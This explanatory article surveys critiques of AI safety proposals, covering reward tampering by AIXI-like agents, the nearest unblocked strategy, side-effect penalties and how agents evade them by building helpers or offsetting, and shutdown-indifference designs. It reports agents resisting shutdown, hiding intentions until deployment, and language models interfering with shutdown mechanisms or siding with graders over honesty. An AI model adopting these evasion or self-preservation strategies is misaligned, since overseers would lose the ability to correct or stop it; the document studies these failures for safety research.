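# AI safety proposals criticised as not robust, and how to judge such criticism fairly

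## What a safety proposal claims and how it can be attacked

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Researchers have proposed rules that forbid certain actions, designs that let people switch a system off, training on human judgements, and mathematical proofs of good behaviour, among other methods. Critics have objected that nearly all of these are not robust, meaning that they may work for the systems and situations their inventors had in mind but would break if something important changed. Sometimes this objection is decisive, and sometimes the critic and the inventor have different dangers in mind. We need a few definitions to tell these cases apart.

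### The parts of a proposal

Much of the older theory concerns agents, which are systems that select actions for the effects they will have on the world. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) defines agents more broadly, as anything that exchanges outputs and inputs with an environment in repeated cycles, which would include a thermostat. The narrower sense matters more for safety, because a system that selects actions for their effects may produce those effects in a way nobody thought of.

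Theorists usually describe an agent's goal with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. The agent tries to maximise expected utility, which is the average of these numbers over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. An even chance of 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5, so the agent prefers it to a certain 4. The utility function doesn't include the designer's reasons for choosing it. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, give the example of a robot whose builders want it to explore, so they reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. The robot can earn the full reward by driving in circles.

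A safety technique is a method of design, training or testing meant to keep an AI system from causing a stated kind of harm. The harm must be stated because no technique covers everything. For example, a filter that stops a chatbot from giving out weapon recipes does not stop a system from resisting shutdown. A technique's threat model is a statement of what could go wrong, who or what could cause it, and what abilities that person or system would have. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier distinguishes cryptography that stops your kid sister from reading your files from cryptography that stops major governments, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky borrows the contrast in *AI safety mindset*, an article on the reference website Arbital. If a cipher keeps out the sister but an intelligence agency can read it, the cipher has failed only if its maker promised that level of protection.

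Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, define a failure mode as a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of not providing safety, and say that every technique has some. Naming a failure mode is therefore not enough to discredit a proposal. It also matters how likely the condition is to arise and whether another protection would catch the failure, since developers increasingly use several techniques together (defence in depth).

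### Four meanings of "not robust"

A technique can work on today's systems and fail as systems grow more capable. Training on human judgements, for instance, depends on the judges' ability to recognise good work, which becomes less reliable as the work gets harder to check. Tests on present systems provide little evidence about this sort of failure, because the system that would expose it does not exist yet.

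A change in surroundings can be enough to make a system fail, even if its abilities have not improved. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite two well-known cases in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right, and an image classifier meant to detect pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. Both looked fine in training, where the shortcut coincided with the real task, but the shortcut no longer matches the task when the coin is moved or the X-rays come from a new hospital.

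Those failures happen by accident, but a search can make even rare failures common. A flaw that only one input in a billion triggers hardly matters when inputs arrive by chance, but it is fatal against an attacker who can find that input and send it every time. The dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* centres on this difference between strange states that a system reaches by chance and strange states that something selects for. The search may come from a person trying to break the technique, or from the AI system's own optimisation, which tries out ways to get a high score when nothing makes it avoid those its designers would dislike.

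The remaining criticism concerns how much money and performance developers lose by using a safety technique, which Dung and Mai call its safety tax. Their example is the proposal to build only AI of the 2010 level. Such systems could not cause a catastrophe, so the proposal works technically. It fails because the benefits of more advanced AI are so large that many developers would build it anyway. This is hardly a lack of robustness in the ordinary sense, but Dung and Mai count it as a failure mode, even for provably safe systems that perform too poorly for anyone to want them.

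Answering one of these complaints often leaves the others unanswered. A filter that takes little compute is still inadequate if a patient attacker can get through it in a few hours. Similarly, a design that stays safe however capable the model becomes provides no protection if it is too slow to run.

### The security mindset

The habit of deliberately looking for flaws comes from computer security. Schneier's 2008 essay *The Security Mindset* contrasts engineers, who think about how to make things work, with security professionals, who think about how to make them fail. Schneier once opened a toy ant farm and found a card to send in with his address so that the company could mail him the ants. His friend was surprised that ants came by mail, but Schneier was struck that the company would send a tube of live ants to any address he gave. Similarly, when he heard about SmartWater, a liquid with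 a unique identifier that owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership, he thought of painting it on someone else's valuables and then calling the police.

Schneier's essay also describes a student on a computer-security course who collected her car from a dealership after giving only her last name, and worked out how a thief could do the same. Schneier was willing to question her analysis, and wondered what the dealer's liability was and whether insurance would cover the loss. He puts noticing the weakness first, but deciding whether it is worth fixing is a separate question that requires knowledge of the business.

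Yudkowsky begins his adaptation with the disclaimer that, if all goes well, an AI system is not an adversary. He regards a plan that depends on outwitting a hostile superhuman system as already lost, so the first line of defence should be a system that is not trying to do harm. He still recommends thinking like a cryptographer, because predicting what a maximising agent will do is closer to a cryptographer's problem than to a bridge builder's. A bridge builder needs to find only one design that stands up, but a cryptographer needs a design that withstands every attack within the opponent's reach, and a long record of failed attacks is only probable evidence that the next will fail. Similarly, anyone who predicts that the agent will do something because it scores well is also claiming that nothing else open to the agent scores better.

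The Arbital article uses a suggestion by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber to illustrate how easily that claim goes wrong. He thought that a drive to improve the compression of sensory data would lead an AI to do science and make art. Both reveal patterns that make data easier to compress, but an agent could improve compression far more by setting up devices that encrypt endless strings of zeros and then disclose the key. The data look random until the key arrives, and can then be compressed to almost nothing. Schmidhuber had compared science and art with doing nothing, but his prediction would be correct only if they improved compression more than every alternative.

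One critic, commenting beneath the article, accepted only part of this. The critic thought it was sensible caution to assume that a maximiser might maximise very well, but much more speculative to assume that any impressive trained system may turn out to be a malicious superintelligence, a step the critic thought the article did not defend. The critic added that some approaches to controlling AI would make systems a hundred times as expensive to run, which seemed more likely to rule them out than the subtle flaws that occupied Yudkowsky's colleagues. Like Schneier's question about insurance, this objection is about which problems to fix first and does not dispute that the flaws exist.

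### AIXI and its reward channel

Yudkowsky's central example is AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter devised as a mathematical definition of intelligence. In each cycle AIXI outputs an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its utility is the sum of all the rewards it will receive. It does not know what environment it is in, so it considers every computable environment that fits its history, giving more weight to those that a shorter program can describe. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run this procedure exactly. Hutter intended people to supply the rewards, because "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong".

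Nick Hay, a student of Hutter's, pointed out that AIXI's reward arrives through a physical channel, say a button that the programmers press when they are pleased. AIXI could get rewards by pleasing them, but taking control of the button would be a better way, and AIXI's formula has no term for what the programmers meant. Yudkowsky stresses that AIXI would then be following Hutter's formula exactly, not malfunctioning.

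Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, put the reasoning into a short proof. ("Wireheading" means seizing one's own reward signal.) Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous step's, where γ is below 1. Suppose also that tampering always yields the full reward of 1, while honest work yields at most r, which is less than 1. Tampering forever then yields a total of 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). Working honestly for one step and tampering ever after yields at most r + γ/(1 − γ), so delaying tampering by one step lowers the total by at least 1 − r. With r at 0.9 and γ at 0.99, the total is 100 for tampering from the start, at most 99.9 for tampering after one honest step, and at most 90 for always working honestly.

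The proof assumes that tampering is always available and certain to succeed. Ring and Orseau relax this assumption by letting the agent be unsure whether it can alter its own inputs. If P is the probability that it can, and r̄ is the reward it expects without tampering in a world where tampering is possible, then an attempt is worth more than P and abstaining is worth less than P·r̄ + (1 − P). The bound on abstaining generously assumes that honest work earns full reward in a world where tampering is impossible. The agent therefore tampers once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not before. That threshold is about 67 per cent for an agent that expects half the maximum reward from honest work, and about 91 per cent for one that expects 0.9 of it. A higher expected reward from honest work delays tampering but does not prevent it in an agent that keeps learning about its surroundings.

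An agent that can give itself maximum reward is dangerous because of what it would do to keep the reward coming. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that such an agent would need electricity and spare parts indefinitely and that, because people might cut off either, it would have a reason to gain control over much of the economy and to hide its intentions until it could. Sealing the reward mechanism inside the agent would not solve the problem, according to *Embedded Agency* (2019), because an agent that understands its situation would still have the same motive to tamper with the mechanism. The agent might also behave well throughout training and take control after deployment, in which case its good behaviour in training would prove little.

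Hutter anticipated some of this in 2003, when he wrote that sufficiently intelligent agents might manipulate or threaten their human teachers, though he considered that a problem with any superhuman intelligence and not with AIXI in particular. Where the reward serves the agent's survival, he thought AIXI could hack its reward but would probably resist, much as most people stay away from hard drugs. Ring and Orseau identify a weakness in this comparison. Drugs impair the user's judgement, but this agent can fix its reward at the maximum and still reason and watch for threats as well as before. Hutter has since sided with the critics. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) accept that agents trained by reward have an incentive to short-circuit the sensor, and propose an agent that instead treats rewards as evidence about a utility function and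 works under a constraint on its actions. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an agent can never rule out that the sending of the reward was itself what satisfied its makers, since no observation could count against that reading.

The point about AIXI is settled, but it is much less clear whether it applies to systems that people actually train. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, grants that AIXI would seize its reward channel but denies that this has any practical relevance. In the training methods he has in mind, reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, and the system doesn't observe or pursue it. If a robot gets reward for putting trash in a can, training strengthens its trash-handling routines. If it later worked out what the reward button does, it would have no particular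 reason to press it, and some reason not to, because pressing it would train the robot away from handling trash.

Some experiments with language models are more relevant to this than others. Africa and Ting trained two small models on several tasks and, in one condition, used each model's grade for its own answer as its reward. On summarising news articles, one model's reward soon reached about 0.95, while the measured quality of its summaries was about 0.05, compared with 0.20 for a version with outside grading. This result is consistent with Turner's position. The training rewarded high grades directly, so it strengthened the habit of writing high grades, which explains the result without assuming that the model was seeking reward.

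The study by Højmark and colleagues is harder to answer. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training, and fine-tuned copies of each on one of two sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who prefer finishing the task. The copies then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise. Among copies of an early version, 40 per cent broke it if they had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 24 per cent if they had learned that it rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent.

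These percentages are shares of test runs, with about 300 runs for each condition. What the model had learned about its grader came to matter far more as training went on, which one would not expect if reward only strengthened habits. Turner had allowed for something like this, acknowledging that training on a broad mix of tasks might reinforce thinking about reward. The size of the effect also varied by task, and siding with a grader is still far less drastic than seizing the channel.

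AIXI is an unusually clear case because Hutter defined his agent with a formula, so critics could calculate what it would do. Most safety proposals, and most objections to them, are less precise. The seven proposals that follow are prohibitions and penalties on side effects, agents that accept being switched off, systems that only answer questions, training on human and AI feedback, debate between AI systems before a human judge, defences against inputs designed to cause errors, and mathematical proofs of safety. They are useful cases because they differ in kind and each has a documented proposal, objection and reply.

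## Forbidding bad actions and penalising side effects

The plainest safety proposal is a list of forbidden actions. If an agent has a utility function, its designers can forbid an action by attaching a large negative number to it. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* imagines programmers doing this repeatedly to an AI whose utility function rewards human happiness. At first the AI organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. The programmers give it more computing power, it comes to understand more of the world, and it starts planning to give people heroin. They notice in time and subtract 100 units of utility for any event in which the AI administers heroin. The story then goes on like this:

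| What the programmers penalise | What the AI plans next |
|---|---|
| The AI gives people heroin | Giving them cocaine |
| The AI gives people any drug on the current list of prohibited drugs | Inventing a happiness drug that is not on the list |
| The AI forces any psychoactive drug on people | Building a separate machine to give them heroin |
| Any machine forces heroin on people | Paying humans to do it |
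| Anyone gives people such drugs against their will | Advertising heroin so that people take it voluntarily |
| An AI persuades people to use drugs | Helping landladies with the garbage again |

All seems well, and the AI keeps getting smarter until it can stop the programmers from changing its utility function. It then thinks of altering people's brains to produce extreme amounts of their own opiates, and looking after the twitching bodies.

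Heroin scored well because it puts brains into the state that the utility function rewards, and none of the prohibitions changes that. So the best remaining option is likely to be very similar to the one just forbidden, which the article calls the nearest unblocked strategy. The last row of the table is the most worrying, because anyone who tested the AI at that point would have found nothing wrong with it.

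The argument applies only if the AI is searching for the highest-scoring option among too many for anyone to check, and its designers can't write down exactly what they value. In noughts and crosses, designers who forbid the centre square can look at the other eight and confirm that none of them would have the same effect. They can't do this for every chemical, machine and business arrangement in the world. Arbital recommends listing what the AI may do instead of what it may not.

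Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepted most of this in a comment beneath the article but doubted that it described a real danger. He wrote that nobody is likely to build a system that maximises something subject to a few ad hoc penalties, because the approach "looks totally doomed". He took the story as an argument against giving AI systems explicit goals to maximise, and expected reasonable people to work on other designs. A reply to him argued that those designs would probably also turn out to maximise something over a rich set of options. Both sides agree about what happens to a strong maximiser with a list of prohibitions, and a story about an imaginary AI can't settle their remaining disagreement about whether advanced AI systems will be maximisers.

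### Penalising side effects of every kind

Designers could avoid the list altogether by penalising any large effect on the world that the task doesn't need. They would then not have to foresee each harm. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain the aim with a vase and an omelette. A robot that is told to cross a room quickly should walk around a vase in its path, but a robot that is told to make an omelette has to break eggs. A strict ban on irreversible actions would protect the vase and rule out the omelette. They therefore subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

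total reward = task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

Here d measures how far the present state of the world differs from a reference state, called the baseline, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Breaking the eggs earns enough reward to be worth the penalty, but walking through the vase saves only a step or two, too little to justify it.

The world changes by itself, so a penalty needs a baseline to separate the agent's effects from everything else. The starting state is the obvious choice. Another is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing from the beginning (the inaction baseline). A third is the state it would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action (the stepwise inaction baseline).

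For d, one could use the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. This measure reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead count how many states the agent has put out of reach. Their measure, relative reachability, is

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) × Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

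where s is the current state, b is the baseline, and the sum runs over all |S| possible states x. R(s; x) is the reachability of x from s. In the simplest version it is 1 if the agent can certainly get from s to x, however long that takes, and 0 if it can't. A discounted version also gives lower values to states that take longer to reach.

In a small example, an agent starts in the top left square of a grid with two rows and three columns. The goal is in the top right square, and a vase stands between them. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move, and it can keep moving after reaching the goal. The direct route takes two moves, breaks the vase and earns 48 points. The detour through the bottom row takes four moves and earns 46, so without a penalty for side effects the agent breaks the vase.

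There are 11 possible states, five with the vase intact (the agent can be in any square but the vase's) and six with it broken, and all are reachable from the start. Once the vase is broken, the five intact states can no longer be reached, so d is 5/11, or about 0.45. The stepwise baseline penalises this loss once. At β = 10 the direct route is worth 48 − 4.5 = 43.5, so the agent takes the detour, which incurs no penalty and is worth 46. At β = 3 the direct route is worth about 46.6, so the agent breaks the vase. If there were no detour, the agent would break the vase even at β = 10, because d never exceeds 1 and the penalty could not cancel out the reward.

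Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalises actions that change how well it could achieve them:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

total reward = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose the only auxiliary goal has a value of 10 if the agent waits and 4 if it acts. The penalty is 6 and the scale 10, so with λ at 0.67 the action reduces the agent's reward by 0.4. An action that raised the value to 16 would reduce it by the same amount. Turner and colleagues penalise gains because an agent gains options by avoiding shutdown.

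The auxiliary goals don't need to include what the designers want, and can even be random. A broken vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, and spilt paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. An agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will therefore usually stay able to pursue the right one when its designers correct its goal.

### What the gridworld experiments found

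Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, toy environments where an agent moves one square at a time. Each allowed a different unwanted behaviour: pushing a crate into a corner it can't be moved out of, bumping into a pacing person, disabling an off-switch, rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back, or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome in each.

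| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| AUP (stepwise baseline) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, penalising only losses | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability (inaction baseline) | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

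The full method passed every test, and each change to its design brought back at least one failure. It normally used 30 random auxiliary goals, but five were enough. Krakovna and colleagues tried many combinations of baseline and measure in their own gridworlds and also found that the stepwise baseline worked best with either relative reachability or attainable utility. In a gridworld where the agent could push a crate into a corner, the cruder measure, based on getting back to the baseline, failed with every baseline they tried.

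These are proofs of concept, and the agents had a lot of help. The AUP agent in the table planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world, and a version that learned without such a model disabled the off-switch. Krakovna and colleagues chose β separately for each world, picking the value that did best on a hidden score of what the designers truly wanted. A designer who had that score in real life could give it to the agent as its reward. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a large λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful, which needs no hidden score. Their agent never finished its task when λ was above 1, and the side effects came back when λ was too small.

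Relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impossible in anything much larger than a gridworld, but AUP needs only the values of some auxiliary goals. According to Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), AUP also made agents behave conservatively in complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow and die.

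### Interfering with others and undoing the task

The failures in the table have different causes, and fixing one has tended to expose another. Krakovna and colleagues show a problem with the starting-state baseline using a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Eating is irreversible, so once the customer eats the dish, the agent can no longer reach many of the states it could reach at the start, and it is penalised for something the customer did. It can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt on its way to the goal, and agents using relative reachability or attainable utility with this baseline did so.

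The inaction baseline fixes this, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, where the agent does nothing, so the agent is penalised at every step that the vase stays intact. If the penalty is 2 a step and 15 steps remain, leaving the vase safe adds up to a penalty of 30. The agent can keep its reward and avoid most of that penalty by putting the vase back on the belt to break. Researchers call this offsetting. It happened with most of the measures that Krakovna and colleagues combined with this baseline. The exceptions were mainly measures that penalised only irreversible losses, and so did not penalise moving the vase.

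With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalised for each action once, when it takes it, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. However, a one-step comparison misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it lands, it would break even if the agent did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two predicted futures, one with the agent's latest action and one without it, assuming in both that the agent does nothing afterwards.

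In a forum post, *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), Krakovna showed that this isn't enough. In the post's example, an agent must accelerate a car to reach its destination, but if it does nothing afterwards, the car will run a red light and hit a pedestrian. The agent is penalised for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it brakes later. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome and adds no further penalty, while braking probably would. The stepwise baseline therefore removes the incentive to undo bad effects as well as good ones.

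Krakovna proposed returning to the inaction baseline and changing the task reward so that the agent earns reward in every state where the vase is safe, not just at the moment of rescue. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, found drawbacks in this. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other side effects. Some tasks have no clear point of completion. An agent that keeps earning reward after it finishes the task also has a reason to avoid being switched off. Lindner and colleagues concluded that offsetting was still an unsolved problem.

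Both inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is safe, which is false for a car on a winding road. If the driver does nothing, the car crashes. An agent driving the car therefore gets no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats, because the crash would have spilt it anyway. "Keep following the road" would be a better default, but someone has to write such a default for each kind of task. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), a later paper by Krakovna's group, rewards the agent for staying able to do other tasks that people might give it next. It proves that, in a world without chance events, such an agent will not interfere with others. The proof assumes that a default policy has already been chosen, and the paper leaves how to choose one to later work.

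### Building a helper

In the examples so far, the agent has followed the penalty's rules, and those rules have been wrong in some detail. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, describes something closer to evasion in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. His agent is rewarded when any robot steps on a blue button. The penalty tracks one auxiliary goal, stepping on a red button, so the agent is penalised whenever it changes how quickly it could get there. The parts of a second robot lie nearby.

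The stepwise baseline never penalises the agent for doing nothing, so the agent only needs to finish building a helper without a penalty and then stand still forever. It assembles the helper beside itself, out of the way of its own route to the red button, and programs it to wait two turns and then pursue the agent's goals. While the helper waits, the agent could still reach the red button as quickly as before, so its attainable value hasn't changed and switching the helper on incurs no penalty. Two turns later, the helper starts acting and the penalty is still zero.

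Predicting further ahead closes this loophole only if the prediction assumes the same inaction as the baseline. The penalty then works like an inaction baseline from the moment the helper exists, but Armstrong finds a way round that too. Suppose the agent starts 8 steps from the red button and is penalised for coming any closer, so it can't use the short corridor to the blue button and has to take one that is 28 turns long. A helper can walk down the short corridor in 9 turns. If each turn's delay multiplies the reward by 0.99, the long walk is worth 0.75 and the helper's walk 0.91, and building the helper earns more reward if it takes fewer than 19 turns. The helper passes close to the red button, but the penalty counts only what the agent itself could achieve. If the agent could order the helper to turn aside and press the red button, the penalty would count that as well, so the agent avoids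 the penalty by giving up control of the helper.

The penalty still gives some protection. The helper can't press the red button without the agent being penalised, because the agent could then achieve the auxiliary goal merely by waiting. The agent also can't use an independent helper to avoid the penalty for weakening itself. Armstrong therefore thinks that helpers do more damage to AUP, which is meant to limit an agent's power, than to relative reachability, which is meant to preserve its options. The argument also works without a helper. An agent that could stop itself from turning while it walked could pass the red button without penalty, since it would have removed its own ability to press it.

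Turner responded by replacing the auxiliary goals with the agent's own task and penalising only gains in its ability to do that task. A helper that kept this ability low would also hinder the agent at its task. Armstrong answered that doing nothing still carried no penalty, and that an agent could program the helper so that no single step of building it looked better than doing nothing. Turner largely agreed about the cause but expected a further design change to fix it, since earlier problems that had seemed fatal to AUP had turned out to be fixable. The new version also loses some of the old one's protection against side effects, because a robot that breaks a vase is usually no better at its task afterwards and so would not be penalised.

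Armstrong worked out by hand what an ideal planner would do, and nobody in this exchange trained an agent that built a helper. His method is a fair way to test a formula meant for very capable agents, but it gives little evidence of how soon a real system would find the trick. One reader commented that the penalty cannot distinguish a helper from a human being. If the formula were changed to count what others can achieve, the agent might have a reason to stop people from becoming good at the auxiliary goal.

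### Which effects should count

A penalty can also fail by stopping the agent from doing anything. Lindner and colleagues point out that in many real environments small actions have large and unpredictable consequences. Even walking about eventually changes the weather. If the penalty is strong enough to matter, every action is heavily penalised and the agent stays still, and if the designers weaken it until the agent moves, it may no longer prevent real damage. The problem is worse for a more capable agent, because it predicts the consequences of its actions in more detail and is penalised for more of them. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the measure must distinguish good, bad and indifferent effects, but much of the appeal of a general penalty was that it avoided that judgement.

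Turner replied in a comment on Krakovna's post, distinguishing two purposes for a penalty. One is to stop a very capable agent from seizing power, which he thought a penalty might do without any information about human values. The other is to avoid ordinary damage, such as running over ten cats instead of two pigeons, and he agreed that this would require some information about human values. AUP would also fail to penalise breaking a vase on the other side of the planet, since the breakage would hardly affect what the agent could achieve.

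### Language-model agents

Researchers seem to have done little to apply these penalties to agents built on language models. The formulas need well-defined states, a do-nothing action and the best achievable value of each auxiliary goal, and none of these is easy to define for an agent that edits files and sends email.

The closest attempt is by Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, who keep the form of the AUP penalty but change what goes into it. Several weaker models score each action the main agent is considering, and the penalty adds up how far their scores differ from the scores they give a cautious default action. The strength of the penalty, λ, adjusts itself after every step:

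new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss measures how harmful the action was, α is the rate of harm the designers will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. Harm above the tolerated rate makes the agent more cautious, and a run of safe actions makes it less cautious. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss is no higher than α in the long run.

One test of the method used text adventure games that tempt the player to lie, steal and betray. In one game, without a penalty, the agent had an avoidable violation rate of 21.5 per cent and an average reward of 54. With a target of 10 per cent, the rate was 10.9 per cent and the reward 49. With a target of 15 per cent, the rate was 12.7 per cent and the reward 55.5. These averages come from ten runs of 100 steps each. The method also came close to its targets in a coding test where the main agent was sometimes instructed to plant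 security flaws.

This solves the problem of choosing λ, which Krakovna and colleagues had solved only with a hidden score, but it assumes that someone can observe the harm after each step. In the games, a separate copy of the main agent's model counted the violations, and the default was whichever action had the fewest. The proof also assumes that the default is harmless and that the overseers always score other actions at least slightly differently from it. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling a long-run average is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. Their penalty is also no longer independent of values, because its protection depends on the judgement of the models that do the scoring. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses an extended form of AUP as one of five components in a theoretical design for agents that accept correction.

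Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, observe that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents when evaluating finished systems. They propose labelling each of the agent's tools according to whether it only computes, reads data, makes a correctable change, or does something that nobody can undo. The agent must ask the user before using a tool with the last label. Tools that send email get this label, even though sending only adds a message to the mailbox, because the recipients will have read it. The proposal returns to the forbidden list, but for a set of tools small enough to label completely, like the squares in noughts and crosses. A tool that runs any command the agent writes would bring back the problem of unblocked neighbours. The small models they trained also tied the habit of asking to particular tool names,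 and asked much less often when the tools were new. Showing the models the labels helped only a little.

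## Making an AI accept being switched off

Designers who can't foresee every harmful action could limit the damage by switching a system off once it causes harm. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to prevent this. Suppose a robot's only goal is to deliver a cup of coffee, and it expects a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Disabling the switch raises its chance of success from 90 to 100 per cent. The robot doesn't need a survival instinct to prefer that option because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". It has a similar reason to stop people from changing its goal, since it won't deliver the coffee if its new goal is to make tea.

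The worry that an AI will resist being switched off is about agents that know about their off-switch and can interfere with it. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, points out that this doesn't apply to MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which doesn't know that people could switch it off and couldn't stop them if it did. Some language models, however, have voiced a wish to avoid shutdown, and some have interfered with shutdown mechanisms in tests.

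Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates, and preferably helps with, attempts to correct it or shut it down, and does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the agent should repair it or at least report the fault. Any new agents it builds should be corrigible too. Most of the paper is about the shutdown button, which they treat as a small model of the wider problem and don't expect anyone to install.

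An agent that can edit its own code will delete a shutdown routine if it sees that the routine lowers its expected utility, as Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains. Penalties for deceiving the programmers or blocking the button have the same weakness as other prohibitions, and Soares and colleagues compare them to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They wanted an agent with no incentive to resist shutdown.

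*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three ways to make an agent accept being switched off. The agent could be indifferent to shutdown, behave as if shutdown were certain not to happen, or be unsure what people want. Armstrong, who devised the first approach, has shown that the second is equivalent to it in a certain sense.

### Making the agent indifferent

The obvious design gives the agent two utility functions. U_N rewards its normal task and applies until somebody presses the shutdown button, after which U_S applies and rewards shutting down. Suppose an agent running a factory expects 100 units of utility from normal operation and 0 from a shutdown, and the programmers have a 50 per cent chance of pressing the button. Its expected utility is 50. If it can trick them in a way that lowers that chance to 10 per cent but takes 2 units off the utility of normal operation, its expected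 utility rises to 0.9 × 98, or about 88.

Raising the reward for shutdown to 150 only reverses the problem. Leaving the programmers alone is then worth 125, but spending 2 units to raise the chance that they press the button to 90 per cent is worth about 145. Such an agent might do something alarming to make the programmers press it.

Armstrong's idea, which he first proposed in 2010, was to adjust the reward for shutdown so that the agent always expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent takes an action a₁, makes an observation o that tells it whether someone has pressed the button, and then takes a second action a₂:

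U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_N(a₁, o, a₂) if nobody has pressed the button

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if somebody has

f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁]

E stands for expected value. The correction term f adds the value the agent would have expected without a button press and subtracts the value it expects from shutting down.

In the factory, if the agent leaves the programmers alone, f is 100 − 0 = 100, so the agent expects 100 whether or not the button is pressed. If it tricks them, f is 98 and it expects 98 in both cases, so tricking them wastes 2 units. Provoking a press is wasteful for the same reason. Once somebody presses the button, the agent's second action can't change f, so the agent does whatever scores best on U_S and shuts down. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will never give up any U_N, however little, to change the chance of a press.

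### What an indifferent agent neglects

Soares and colleagues then showed where the formula fails. Suppose the factory agent is about to write the software for some heavy machinery. It can save a little time by leaving out the code that stops the machines when someone presses the button, which raises the utility it expects from normal operation from 100 to 101. A shutdown in which the machines keep running would be a disaster, worth −1,000 on U_S. But f is now 101 − (−1,000) = 1,101, which offsets that loss, so the agent still expects 101 after a press. It therefore leaves the code out, and would do so however terrible the shutdown. The correction term has cancelled this agent's concern about shutdown altogether, whereas the earlier agent built a helper to get round its penalty. Arbital's lesson is that designers should never put a minus sign in front of a utility function.

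In the other failure, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it just watches. It could also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The formula values every outcome by what the agent expects when the button isn't pressed. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so building the arm is worth 10. The arm has no effect on the coin, but the agent acts as if it did. This is harmless with a coin, but an agent that can't reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage whenever things go badly, so that people press the button for it. If it expected people to press the button after good news, it would have a reason to persuade them not to.

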